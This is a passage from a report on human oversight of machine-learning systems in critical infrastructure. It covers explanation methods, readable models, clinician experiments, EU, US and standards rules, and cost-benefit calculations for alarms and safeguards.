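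Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. If one method lists temperature, weekday and holidays as the top three, and another lists temperature, morning demand and humidity, their feature agreement is 1/3.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The sample is small and dates from 2022, but the participants used such tools at work, so a control-room operator with only a few minutes to decide is unlikely to do better.

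Two explanations can differ without either being wrong. The interventional and observational figures for the stale forecast differ because they measure different things. An operator can avoid much of the confusion by having engineers choose one method for a stated purpose before launch and showing only that method's results in the control room.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that these problems are a reason to stop explaining black boxes, models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by their owners. She says people should instead use readable models in high-stakes settings, because their explanations describe exactly what the models compute.

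Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of readability. For data in tables with meaningful columns, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had come about. The team's most accurate models used few inputs.

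Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched it perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin thinks this happened when journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their simplified model depended on race, but COMPAS may use only inputs that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

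People can more easily combine outside knowledge with a model they can read. If a forecaster learns that a factory using 300 MW has closed, and the formula shows that the model still counts it, the forecaster can subtract 300 MW from the forecast. With a black box, the forecaster can't be sure whether the model has already accounted for the closure. Mistakes are also more likely when a model needs many inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if each is wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The same arithmetic applies to a forecast with 130 data feeds.

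*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's secret model. According to Rudin, machine-learning pollution models rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

One good reply to this case is that accuracy does suffer on some problems. Additive models, a popular readable type, draw one curve for each input and add up the results. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds them competitive on tables, especially small ones, but weaker where many inputs act in combination. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an additive model called EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used black box, on a collection of regression problems, though black boxes as a group still did better. Rudin's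 claim holds up quite well for a demand forecast built from a table of temperatures and dates, but it is much harder to apply to AI weather models, which learn from maps of the whole atmosphere.

Another reply is that "readable" models may be hard to read in practice. EBM can include surfaces that show how pairs of inputs jointly affect a prediction. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says these surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike replaces each surface with a simple bump. On six datasets, this came close to the accuracy of the full models, but accuracy still depended on how many bumps a person would have to inspect. The trade-off between accuracy and readability, which Rudin calls a myth, may therefore still exist in a milder form within readable models.

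Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in an experiment cited by Krishna and colleagues. The linear forecast in the table above is easy to read, yet it was 2,000 MW too low because of a stale input, which people could not detect by reading the formula.

A grid operator should probably still try a readable model first when forecasting demand, because trying one takes little effort and makes faults easier to trace later. Rudin identifies a commercial obstacle to such models, because a vendor that can charge for a secret formula would struggle to charge for one that fits on a page.

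### Explanations at the moment of decision

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped supervisors reject wrong predictions and accept right ones. Researchers have tested this with medical professionals, and the results are mostly disappointing.

In the clearest test of wrong predictions, Jabbour and colleagues asked doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose written cases of patients with breathing problems such as pneumonia and heart failure. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided level. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and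 explanations did not undo that loss.

The explanations did reveal the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from an explanation, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area, recognise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discard the prediction. More capable models would make such errors less often, but there is no reason to think they would make clinicians better at these steps.

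Explanations seem to add little when predictions are mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

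Positive results can depend on which cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes people follow advice more often will look helpful in such a test. Such a test can show that explanations reduce mistaken overrides (f in the break-even rule), but not how they affect the share of AI errors that people catch (c).

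### Outcome feedback

The results may be poor partly because participants never found out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, tested this by reanalysing the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. They recorded whether each experiment told participants the right answer afterwards, which is called outcome feedback. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

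The table compares the performance of people working with AI with that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. A negative g means the combination did worse. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
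| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The estimate for explanations without feedback is negative, and it is the only one clearly different from zero. With feedback added, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes a moderate loss. The difference between these two estimates is 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is above zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

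Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. A forecaster who sees the model's reasons and the outcome each day might discover, for example, that the model gives humidity too much weight. Without the outcomes, the forecaster has no way to tell good reasons from bad ones and may find both equally convincing.

Berger and colleagues stress that the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers allowed for other features of the studies, such as the type of task. But the 0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons in just four studies, whose tasks included predicting reoffending, judging beer reviews and labelling images.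 All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

Feedback is also harder to give in some critical systems than in others. A demand forecast can be checked the next day, so a control room could easily show each forecast and its explanation beside the actual demand. If a planner replaces a bearing after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have failed unless a technician takes it apart. A patient treated early for sepsis may recover whether or not the risk score was right. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

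Even with perfect daily feedback, a forecaster mostly learns that the model is right. That should reduce mistaken overrides, but it gives the forecaster almost no practice with rare faults such as a frozen temperature feed. Simulator drills could provide that practice if they showed the explanation along with the outcome.

### Explaining weaknesses instead of reasons

Supervisors may benefit more from knowing when a model tends to fail than from knowing why it gave a particular answer. In a 2025 experiment that Berger and colleagues cite, Tobias Rieger and colleagues found that explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved the joint performance of person and AI in a dynamic control task. Conditions in such a task keep changing while the person works, which makes it more like running a plant than judging images.

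In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that technical details, such as which inputs carried most weight, are often unhelpful or confusing to users. It recommends telling users what a system does well and badly, and showing its confidence as low, medium or high, because people struggle to use exact percentages.

For the invented grid, a card beside the forecast might list three weaknesses: temperatures above 38 °C, public holidays, and days when a large factory is closed. Such a card suits the narrower supervisory job described earlier. Engineers can find many of these weaknesses by sorting past errors by weather, date and region, but not those that have never shown up in the records. If the temperature feed has always worked, the card would not mention its failure unless someone thought to test what happens when it stops.

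### Explanations in control rooms

There is little evidence from power grid operators. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) designed a test of a tool that recommends what to do if a piece of grid equipment fails. They measured how long the task took, how far the grid exceeded its limits, how much the user trusted the tool, and how much the time between the user's heartbeats varied, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. Their results come from a single pilot participant, so they show that the method is workable but provide very little evidence about operators in general.

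*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, draws on work with grid, railway and air traffic organisations in Europe. Each decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Railway staff may have only minutes after an accident. An explanation is useless if it takes longer to study than the operator has left to decide.

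Grid engineers already have a better way to check some recommendations. Mussi and colleagues report that engineers explore possible actions by hand and verify them in a simulator. If an AI assistant recommends switching a line, the engineer can simulate the switch and see whether any other line overloads, without knowing why the assistant chose it. This resembles the Simplex architecture, where a simple check on the outcome replaces trust in the reasoning. The check works only if the simulator models the grid accurately, and it can't be used for forecasts, because no simulation can confirm tomorrow's demand. Explanations are therefore likely to matter more for forecasts and risk scores than for recommended actions.

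### Debugging, audit and investigation

The case for explanations is stronger when nobody has to act on them immediately. Engineers can take days to study an odd result, change an input, run the model again and compare several methods. They also usually know the right answer by then, and Berger and colleagues found more promising results when the right answer was known.

In the stale feed example, an investigator finds the next day that the model used 25 °C while the weather service recorded 35 °C. The investigator runs the model again with the correct temperature and compares the two explanations. The contribution of temperature rises from −500 to +1,500 MW and the others stay the same, so the wrong temperature accounts for the entire 2,000 MW error. The figures in the first explanation were easy to overlook on the day, but someone with a correct temperature reading can use them to identify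 the exact cause.

A structured review can help people find a model's faults. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts the after-action review, a step-by-step discussion that soldiers hold after an exercise, for people assessing an AI system. A control room could hold such a review whenever a forecast error exceeds the reserve, using the model's explanation as evidence alongside the data logs.

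Auditors can also track explanations over time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) covers monitoring how much each input contributes to a model's predictions when the outcomes aren't yet known. For a linear model, this adds nothing to an ordinary drift test, because each contribution is the input on a different scale. For a complex model, it can separate drift that affects the predictions from drift that doesn't. That could have been useful in the Toronto hospitals described earlier, where only some equipment changes affected the model.

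In an audit, unlike in debugging, the company under review may choose the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite work showing that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. If several methods give different answers, a company can present the most flattering one. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the method and the measure of faithfulness in advance, or by running the model directly.

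Investigators also need records of how a system was built. Investigators reviewing the 2023 flight-planning failure could trace a missing safety check to a 2021 rewrite only because they had the older version to compare. For a machine learning model, the equivalent is to store the training data and, for every prediction, the inputs, the output and the exact model version. Without these records, which most utilities may lack, nobody can apply an explanation method to a past prediction.

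## What laws, standards and regulators require

Whether an operator must keep such records depends on where it is and what the model does. In the European Union, organisations that use a high-risk AI system will have to keep its logs for at least six months. Most American utilities have only non-binding guidance on AI systems.

### Joint guidance on operational technology

The fullest advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency CISA wrote with eight partners, including Australia's ACSC. It is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They don't have to follow it, and nobody checks whether they do.

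The agencies want operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to log the inputs and outputs. Operators should test a new system away from live equipment first. Their contracts should require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and should let the operator switch AI features off. The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, because the thresholds described earlier for returning to non-AI systems depend on having that fallback.

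For closed-loop use, they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They do not ban such control, and their list of established and possible uses includes small models inside local controllers that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The advice fits some cases badly, such as a grid disturbance that leaves no time for human approval.

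Their firmest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean physical safety, and their main reason is that these models can fabricate plausible but false answers. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so they probably do this less often now. But an operator would still need to know how often a model fails in its own plant, which can't be inferred from general progress. CISA also notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, which makes tests harder to repeat. Under this warning, California's grid operator could still use a language model to manage requests for planned maintenance.

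The agencies are less consistent about explainability. They suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, so that staff can check its outputs. Later they call it "an open question" whether explanation tools, which mainly help developers, would be adequate for operational technology, and the experiments with clinicians also give reason to doubt that they would be.

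### Which predictions the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Most of these rules apply to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, but some apply to deployers, the organisations that use it. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

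Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The test now works roughly like this:

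1. If the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, it is a safety component.
2. If its failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever the provider intended.
3. Otherwise, a system used only for such things as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation is not.

An alarm that predicts gas leaks clearly qualifies under the first step, but a demand forecast is harder to classify. It is used to schedule power plants, so it would have to qualify under the second step. On the day of the stale feed, a wrong forecast could leave customers without power, including people who rely on medical equipment at home. But an explanatory passage in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure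 monitors, and a grid can hardly function without a demand forecast. Lawyers could argue either way, so one of the most common predictive outputs in grid control rooms may fall outside the Act's strictest rules.

A provider can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, if the system meets certain conditions. The provider must write down its reasoning and show it to a national authority on request.

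Air traffic control is not on the list. Civil aviation has its own EU law, and the Act's requirements apply to it only if the European Commission takes them into account when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices that need an outside assessment stay directly under the Act, but the Commission can waive requirements that medical-device law already covers equally well.

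### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Four articles contain most of the safeguards. The table applies them to the stale feed, assuming that the forecast counts as high-risk.

| Article | Main requirement | Effect on the day of the stale feed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | None, because the fault is in the live data |
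| 13, transparency | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits | Helps if the instructions warn about stale inputs |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system | Helps if the forecaster can see the 25 °C reading |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Accuracy must be appropriate, and the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups | Could justify a stale-data check or a second feed |

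Another article makes deployers responsible for the relevance of live input data, but only as far as they control it. A grid operator, for example, may have little control over a weather service's feed. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs, as in the hospital whose successful treatments made sick patients look safe.

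Article 14 comes close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, and deployers must give supervisors the necessary training, authority and support. A more general duty to train staff has become weaker. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, shows that providers and deployers previously had to aim for "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures that support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

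None of the four articles sets a minimum figure. They use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", although providers must state the accuracy they achieve. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for data, human oversight or accuracy.

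Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess those systems themselves. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms them. It excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because software selected its district for disconnection could not use this right. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked too low could use it, because Annex III lists triage separately. The article covers only systems listed in that annex, so it also excludes a sepsis score that is high-risk solely as a medical device.

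### When the European rules apply

The rules for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Older systems get a longer exemption. If the invented grid installs a high-risk system in November 2027, the system does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. The supplier can also keep selling the same model to other grids after the deadline if it lawfully sold or installed at least one unit before then. If the same system were launched in January 2028, it would have to comply immediately. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which probably affects Svenska kraftnät, a Swedish government agency,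 but not a privately owned grid company.

The amended article does not specify whether retraining is a significant change in design. If retraining does not count, an operator could retrain a model on entirely new data every month and the model would stay exempt. If it does count, an operator might avoid a useful update to keep the exemption, and drift would make the old model steadily worse.

### Functional safety standards

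Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as the tank's separate thermostat. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, is voluntary, but regulators and customers often use it as a benchmark. An assessor independent of the designers judges whether a system meets the standard.

Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table shows the limits for functions needed no more than once a year. The last column shows how many realistic tests in a row the equipment would have to pass to show, with 95% confidence, that its probability of failure is within the limit for that level. This is calculated as ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the highest probability of failure allowed.

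| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Suppose the model that controls the tank heater overheats the tank once in ten years, and the company accepts a ruined tank once in 5,000 years. The thermostat may then fail at most 10 / 5,000 = 0.2% of the times it has to act, which corresponds to SIL 2. The operator in the earlier example would be too late in 23% of cases, which does not meet even SIL 1.

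Engineers can estimate a thermostat's reliability from the failure records of its parts. Software does not wear out, so the standard relies mainly on lists of development techniques instead. One list in the 2010 edition includes AI for fault correction and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. Engineers who use it anyway have to justify their choice. The entry concerns AI that responds to faults while a system is running. It was not written with today's neural networks in mind, and it is a weak basis for judging whether a neural network could perform a safety function itself.

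ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers more of this ground. It gives advice and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would make it acceptable.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

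It also sorts uses by their effect on safety, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that cannot affect safety at all. The heater model falls in between because the thermostat performs the safety function, but has to act more often if the model is bad. If the model overheats the tank every year instead of every ten years, the thermostat must fail no more than 0.02% of the times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. Improving the model can therefore make the safety equipment cheaper, even though nobody relies on the model for safety.

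ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the report, was still in development in 2025. Its planned parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, which would give assessors something to check a system against. CISA and its partners observe that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, not operational technology. They single out three documents from the European standards body ETSI, all about security.

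### American medical-device law

American law on medical devices deals with retraining more directly than the EU AI Act. Manufacturers normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a device. Since 2022 they have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. In guidance from 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, such as the accuracy a retrained model must reach before hospitals receive it.

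Manufacturers must follow the law, but the guidance is not binding. Each manufacturer proposes an accuracy figure for its own device, and the FDA can reject that figure. The agency sets no single figure for all devices.

The same body of law treats explainability as a reason for less regulation. Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. A doctor who can check the reasons is a safeguard in principle, but the opportunity to review a recommendation is weak evidence that anyone will find its errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

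### Rules for American utilities

New York's order of 17 September 2026 requires utilities to report their use of AI but, as far as news coverage shows, does not require any particular safeguard. Utilities must file twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must list their uses of AI and state whether each model is generative or a more traditional kind of machine learning. The first reports were due by mid-November.

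*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports on what it calls an audit of AI use by New York utilities. Rory Christian, who chairs the state's Public Service Commission, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. One concern is that AI models may fabricate information. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would supply the inventory.

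For the invented grid, such a report would show that a machine-learning model forecasts demand, but not necessarily whether anyone checks the temperature feed. Still, a regulator needs to know where utilities use AI to decide sensibly which safeguards to require.

Some binding rules apply to AI without mentioning it. NERC reliability standard TOP-010-1(i), which took effect in 2018, requires transmission operators to assess the quality of the real-time data they use to monitor the grid. It also requires a system that warns staff when the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in August 2003. Operators have the same duties when they use an AI tool to support real-time monitoring. But each operator writes its own criteria for data quality, and a weather feed used only for tomorrow's forecast may fall outside the standard.

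### Who decides how good a safeguard must be

The joint guidance and the AI Act both call for testing, records, a fallback and people who can intervene. They differ on explanations. The Act requires outputs that deployers can interpret, while the agencies behind the guidance doubt that current explainability tools are adequate. Under IEC 61508, explanations are not always needed. If a simple thermostat makes the tank safe, nobody has to understand the heater model. The Simplex architecture is based on the same reasoning.

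The larger difference is in who sets the required performance.

| Instrument | Binding on | Who checks | Required performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Thresholds chosen by the operator |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers and deployers | The provider, then national authorities | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider must state |
| IEC 61508 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Independent assessor | A numerical target for each safety function |
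| American medical-device law | Manufacturers | FDA, before sale | Criteria proposed by the manufacturer and reviewed by the FDA |
| NERC TOP-010-1(i) | Transmission operators and similar bodies | Regional auditors | Data-quality criteria written by the operator |
| New York order | Utilities in the state | Public Service Commission | None |

There is a good case for not setting a fixed level of performance. If a law required supervisors to catch half of a model's errors, a supervisor who met that target could still make a very accurate model worse under the break-even rule. A forecast could meet a minimum average accuracy by doing well on mild days, yet fail in every storm. A fixed number can also be wrong, as was the response time that American guidelines assumed for pilots before the 737 MAX crashes.

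The argument against letting operators choose their own criteria is that they can choose easy ones, especially if safeguards cost money and failures are rare. An inspector can hardly prove that a backup is not "as resilient as possible". Vague rules also burden careful companies, which cannot tell when they have done enough. A large supplier can pay lawyers to work this out, but a small one may give up or spend far more on paperwork than on safety.

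Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the Omnibus mainly provided more time. The delay helps if the missing standards arrive before December 2027, but otherwise providers will face the same uncertainty with a later deadline.

The American approach to medical devices seems the best compromise, because it lets requirements vary without leaving the company as the only judge. A grid operator could propose its own targets and have a regulator review them before launch. The operator would then report results, such as how quickly it detects a frozen feed, what share of planted errors its staff catch, and how much of the load its fallback carried in the last test. New York could add these figures to its twice-yearly reports without setting a single minimum for every utility. The commission could then see which utilities had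 unusually weak safeguards and ask them why.

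## Weighing the safeguards against the benefits of automation

A utility with weak safeguards may reply that stronger ones would cost more than the failures they prevent. To test that reply, a regulator can put both sides in the same units:

net benefit = harm avoided − cost of delay − staff − false alarms − faults the safeguard adds

In the invented grid, an alarm sounds when the first and second forecasts differ by more than 1,200 MW. Suppose the temperature feed freezes on one hot day every two years, and a shortfall costs $5 million. With one forecast, the expected cost is 0.5 × 80% × $5 million = $2 million a year. The alarm catches 91% of these freezes, which cuts the expected cost to about $0.2 million a year. The forecaster has hours to respond, so the delay adds nothing to that cost.

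| Item | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Shortfall costs avoided | $1,800,000 |
| Second weather service | −$100,000 |
| Staff time for 17 false alarms | −$8,500 |
| Faults in the added software | −$100,000 |
| Net benefit | about $1,600,000 |

If the feed freezes only once in 50 years, the first row falls to $72,000 and the second forecast no longer pays for itself. The result depends mostly on how often the feed fails, which is the figure an operator is least likely to know. It is easy to forget that a safeguard also adds complexity, which CISA and its partners list among the risks of bringing AI into a plant.

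### A person or a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a narrower choice: whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. Their method needs the miss rate and false alarm rate of each candidate, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If correct decisions count as zero, the expected cost of either candidate is:

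p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × a × C_false

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is the share of failures the candidate misses, and a is the share of healthy cases in which it raises a false alarm. C_miss and C_false are the costs of a missed failure and a false alarm.

Suppose 1% of a company's machines are faulty. An inspector misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy machines. A model misses 10% of faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy machines. A false alarm costs $1,000.

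| Cost of a miss | Inspector, per machine checked | Model, per machine checked | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50 | $70 | Inspector |
| $100,000 | $210 | $150 | Model |

The two candidates cost the same when a miss costs $39,600. Which one is better depends on the cost of a miss and on how common faults are, so a company cannot choose between them from their error rates alone. If 5% of the machines were faulty, the model would be cheaper even if a miss cost $20,000.

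Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis covers only the accuracy of a decision, not its speed. They describe a related model by Inagaki (1999) for emergencies with limited time to respond, such as an engine failure just before an aircraft becomes too fast to abandon takeoff. In that model, automation should have control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

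The formula can account for lateness by counting a late response as a miss. The operator of the overheating tank had 45 seconds to spare in the time budget but was still too late in 23% of cases. An inspector who recognises 80% of faults but is also late 23% of the time catches only 0.80 × 0.77 = 62% of them. If a miss costs $20,000, the inspector's cost rises from $50 to $87 per machine, and the model becomes the cheaper choice.

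### When to act on an alarm

The same costs determine how certain someone should be of a fault before acting. Let q be the probability of a fault, given everything known at that moment. Acting is a mistake if the machine is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false. Waiting is a mistake if the machine is faulty, and its expected cost is q × C_miss. Acting is better when:

(1 − q) × C_false < q × C_miss

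which rearranges to:

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $1,000 and a miss costs $20,000, the threshold is 4.8%, so the company should inspect a machine whose probability of a fault is above that, even if it is probably healthy. If a miss costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 1%. C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent, not the whole cost of the fault. If an inspection would prevent only half of the $20,000 loss, the threshold rises to 9.1%.

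*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a control-room example in which an alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Inspecting an empty container wastes 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. By the threshold rule, the operator should inspect it only if the chance that milk remains is above 750 / (750 + 5,040) = 13%. When the operator also thinks the container is empty, that chance is 0.003%. The alert is so reliable that the operator should start cleaning even when they suspect it is wrong. The paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is therefore zero, because an operator who should always comply adds nothing to the decision.

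The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Many models rank cases correctly but give uncalibrated scores, so an operator has to check past cases to learn how often a fault followed each score.

### Base rates

Like the hourly data check described earlier, a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 machines, of which 1% are faulty, and its model detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy machines. It raises 90 real alarms among the 100 faulty machines and 495 false ones among the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. In general:

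share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a)

| Machines with a fault | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

Detecting every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real faults only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Good maintenance lowers this share because it leaves fewer real faults to find.

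An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. If 15% of alarms are real, there are about 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so answering every alarm saves money if a missed fault costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. An inexpensive second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the model and errs independently, 77% of the machines flagged by both are really faulty, but requiring both to agree catches only 81% of faults. A second test that reads the same sensor would not be independent, because a sensor fault could cause both to fail.

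These calculations assume that staff answer every alarm. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an alarm and its operator as one system and finds that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the two together. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person with an alarm might do better than a person alone only if false alarms were fairly rare.

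Suppose staff answer half the alarms when 15% are real, so they find 45 of the 100 faults. With a stricter setting, the model detects 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy machines, so 45% of the alarms are real. If staff then answer 90% of the alarms, they find 72 faults, even though the model detects fewer than before. A less sensitive alarm may therefore help staff find more faults, but the operator has to measure how staff respond to know whether it does.

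### The generator in the joint guidance

Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes a fictional assessment in which an organisation considers using AI to maintain an industrial generator. The organisation aims to detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It also lists the people affected, the data the system needs, and limits such as using no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The agencies advise organisations to consider whether an established method would be enough before turning to AI.

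The only risk in the assessment is that the company might replace equipment too early. It omits missed failures, although a maintenance team that trusts the system might skip an inspection that would have found the fault. It requires false alarms to be "rare" without giving a number, and it leaves out how often generators fail, what the AI costs and what the staff would do without it. The assessment is a short illustration, but a company that copied it could not tell whether the targets are achievable.

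Suppose a company has 200 generators with ten failures a year in total. A failure stops a generator for 20 days, a planned repair for five and an inspection for one. The model checks every generator once a month. It detects nine of the ten failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 2,390 checks, or about 120 a year.

| | Days of downtime per year |
|---|---|
| Without the model: ten failures | 200 |
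| With the model: one missed failure | 20 |
| Nine planned repairs | 45 |
| 129 inspections | 129 |
| Total with the model | 194 |

Downtime falls by only 3%, because inspecting healthy generators causes almost as much downtime as the model prevents. To reach its 25% target, the company would have to keep false alarms below about 3.2% of checks. That target could therefore have been used to define "rare" as a number.

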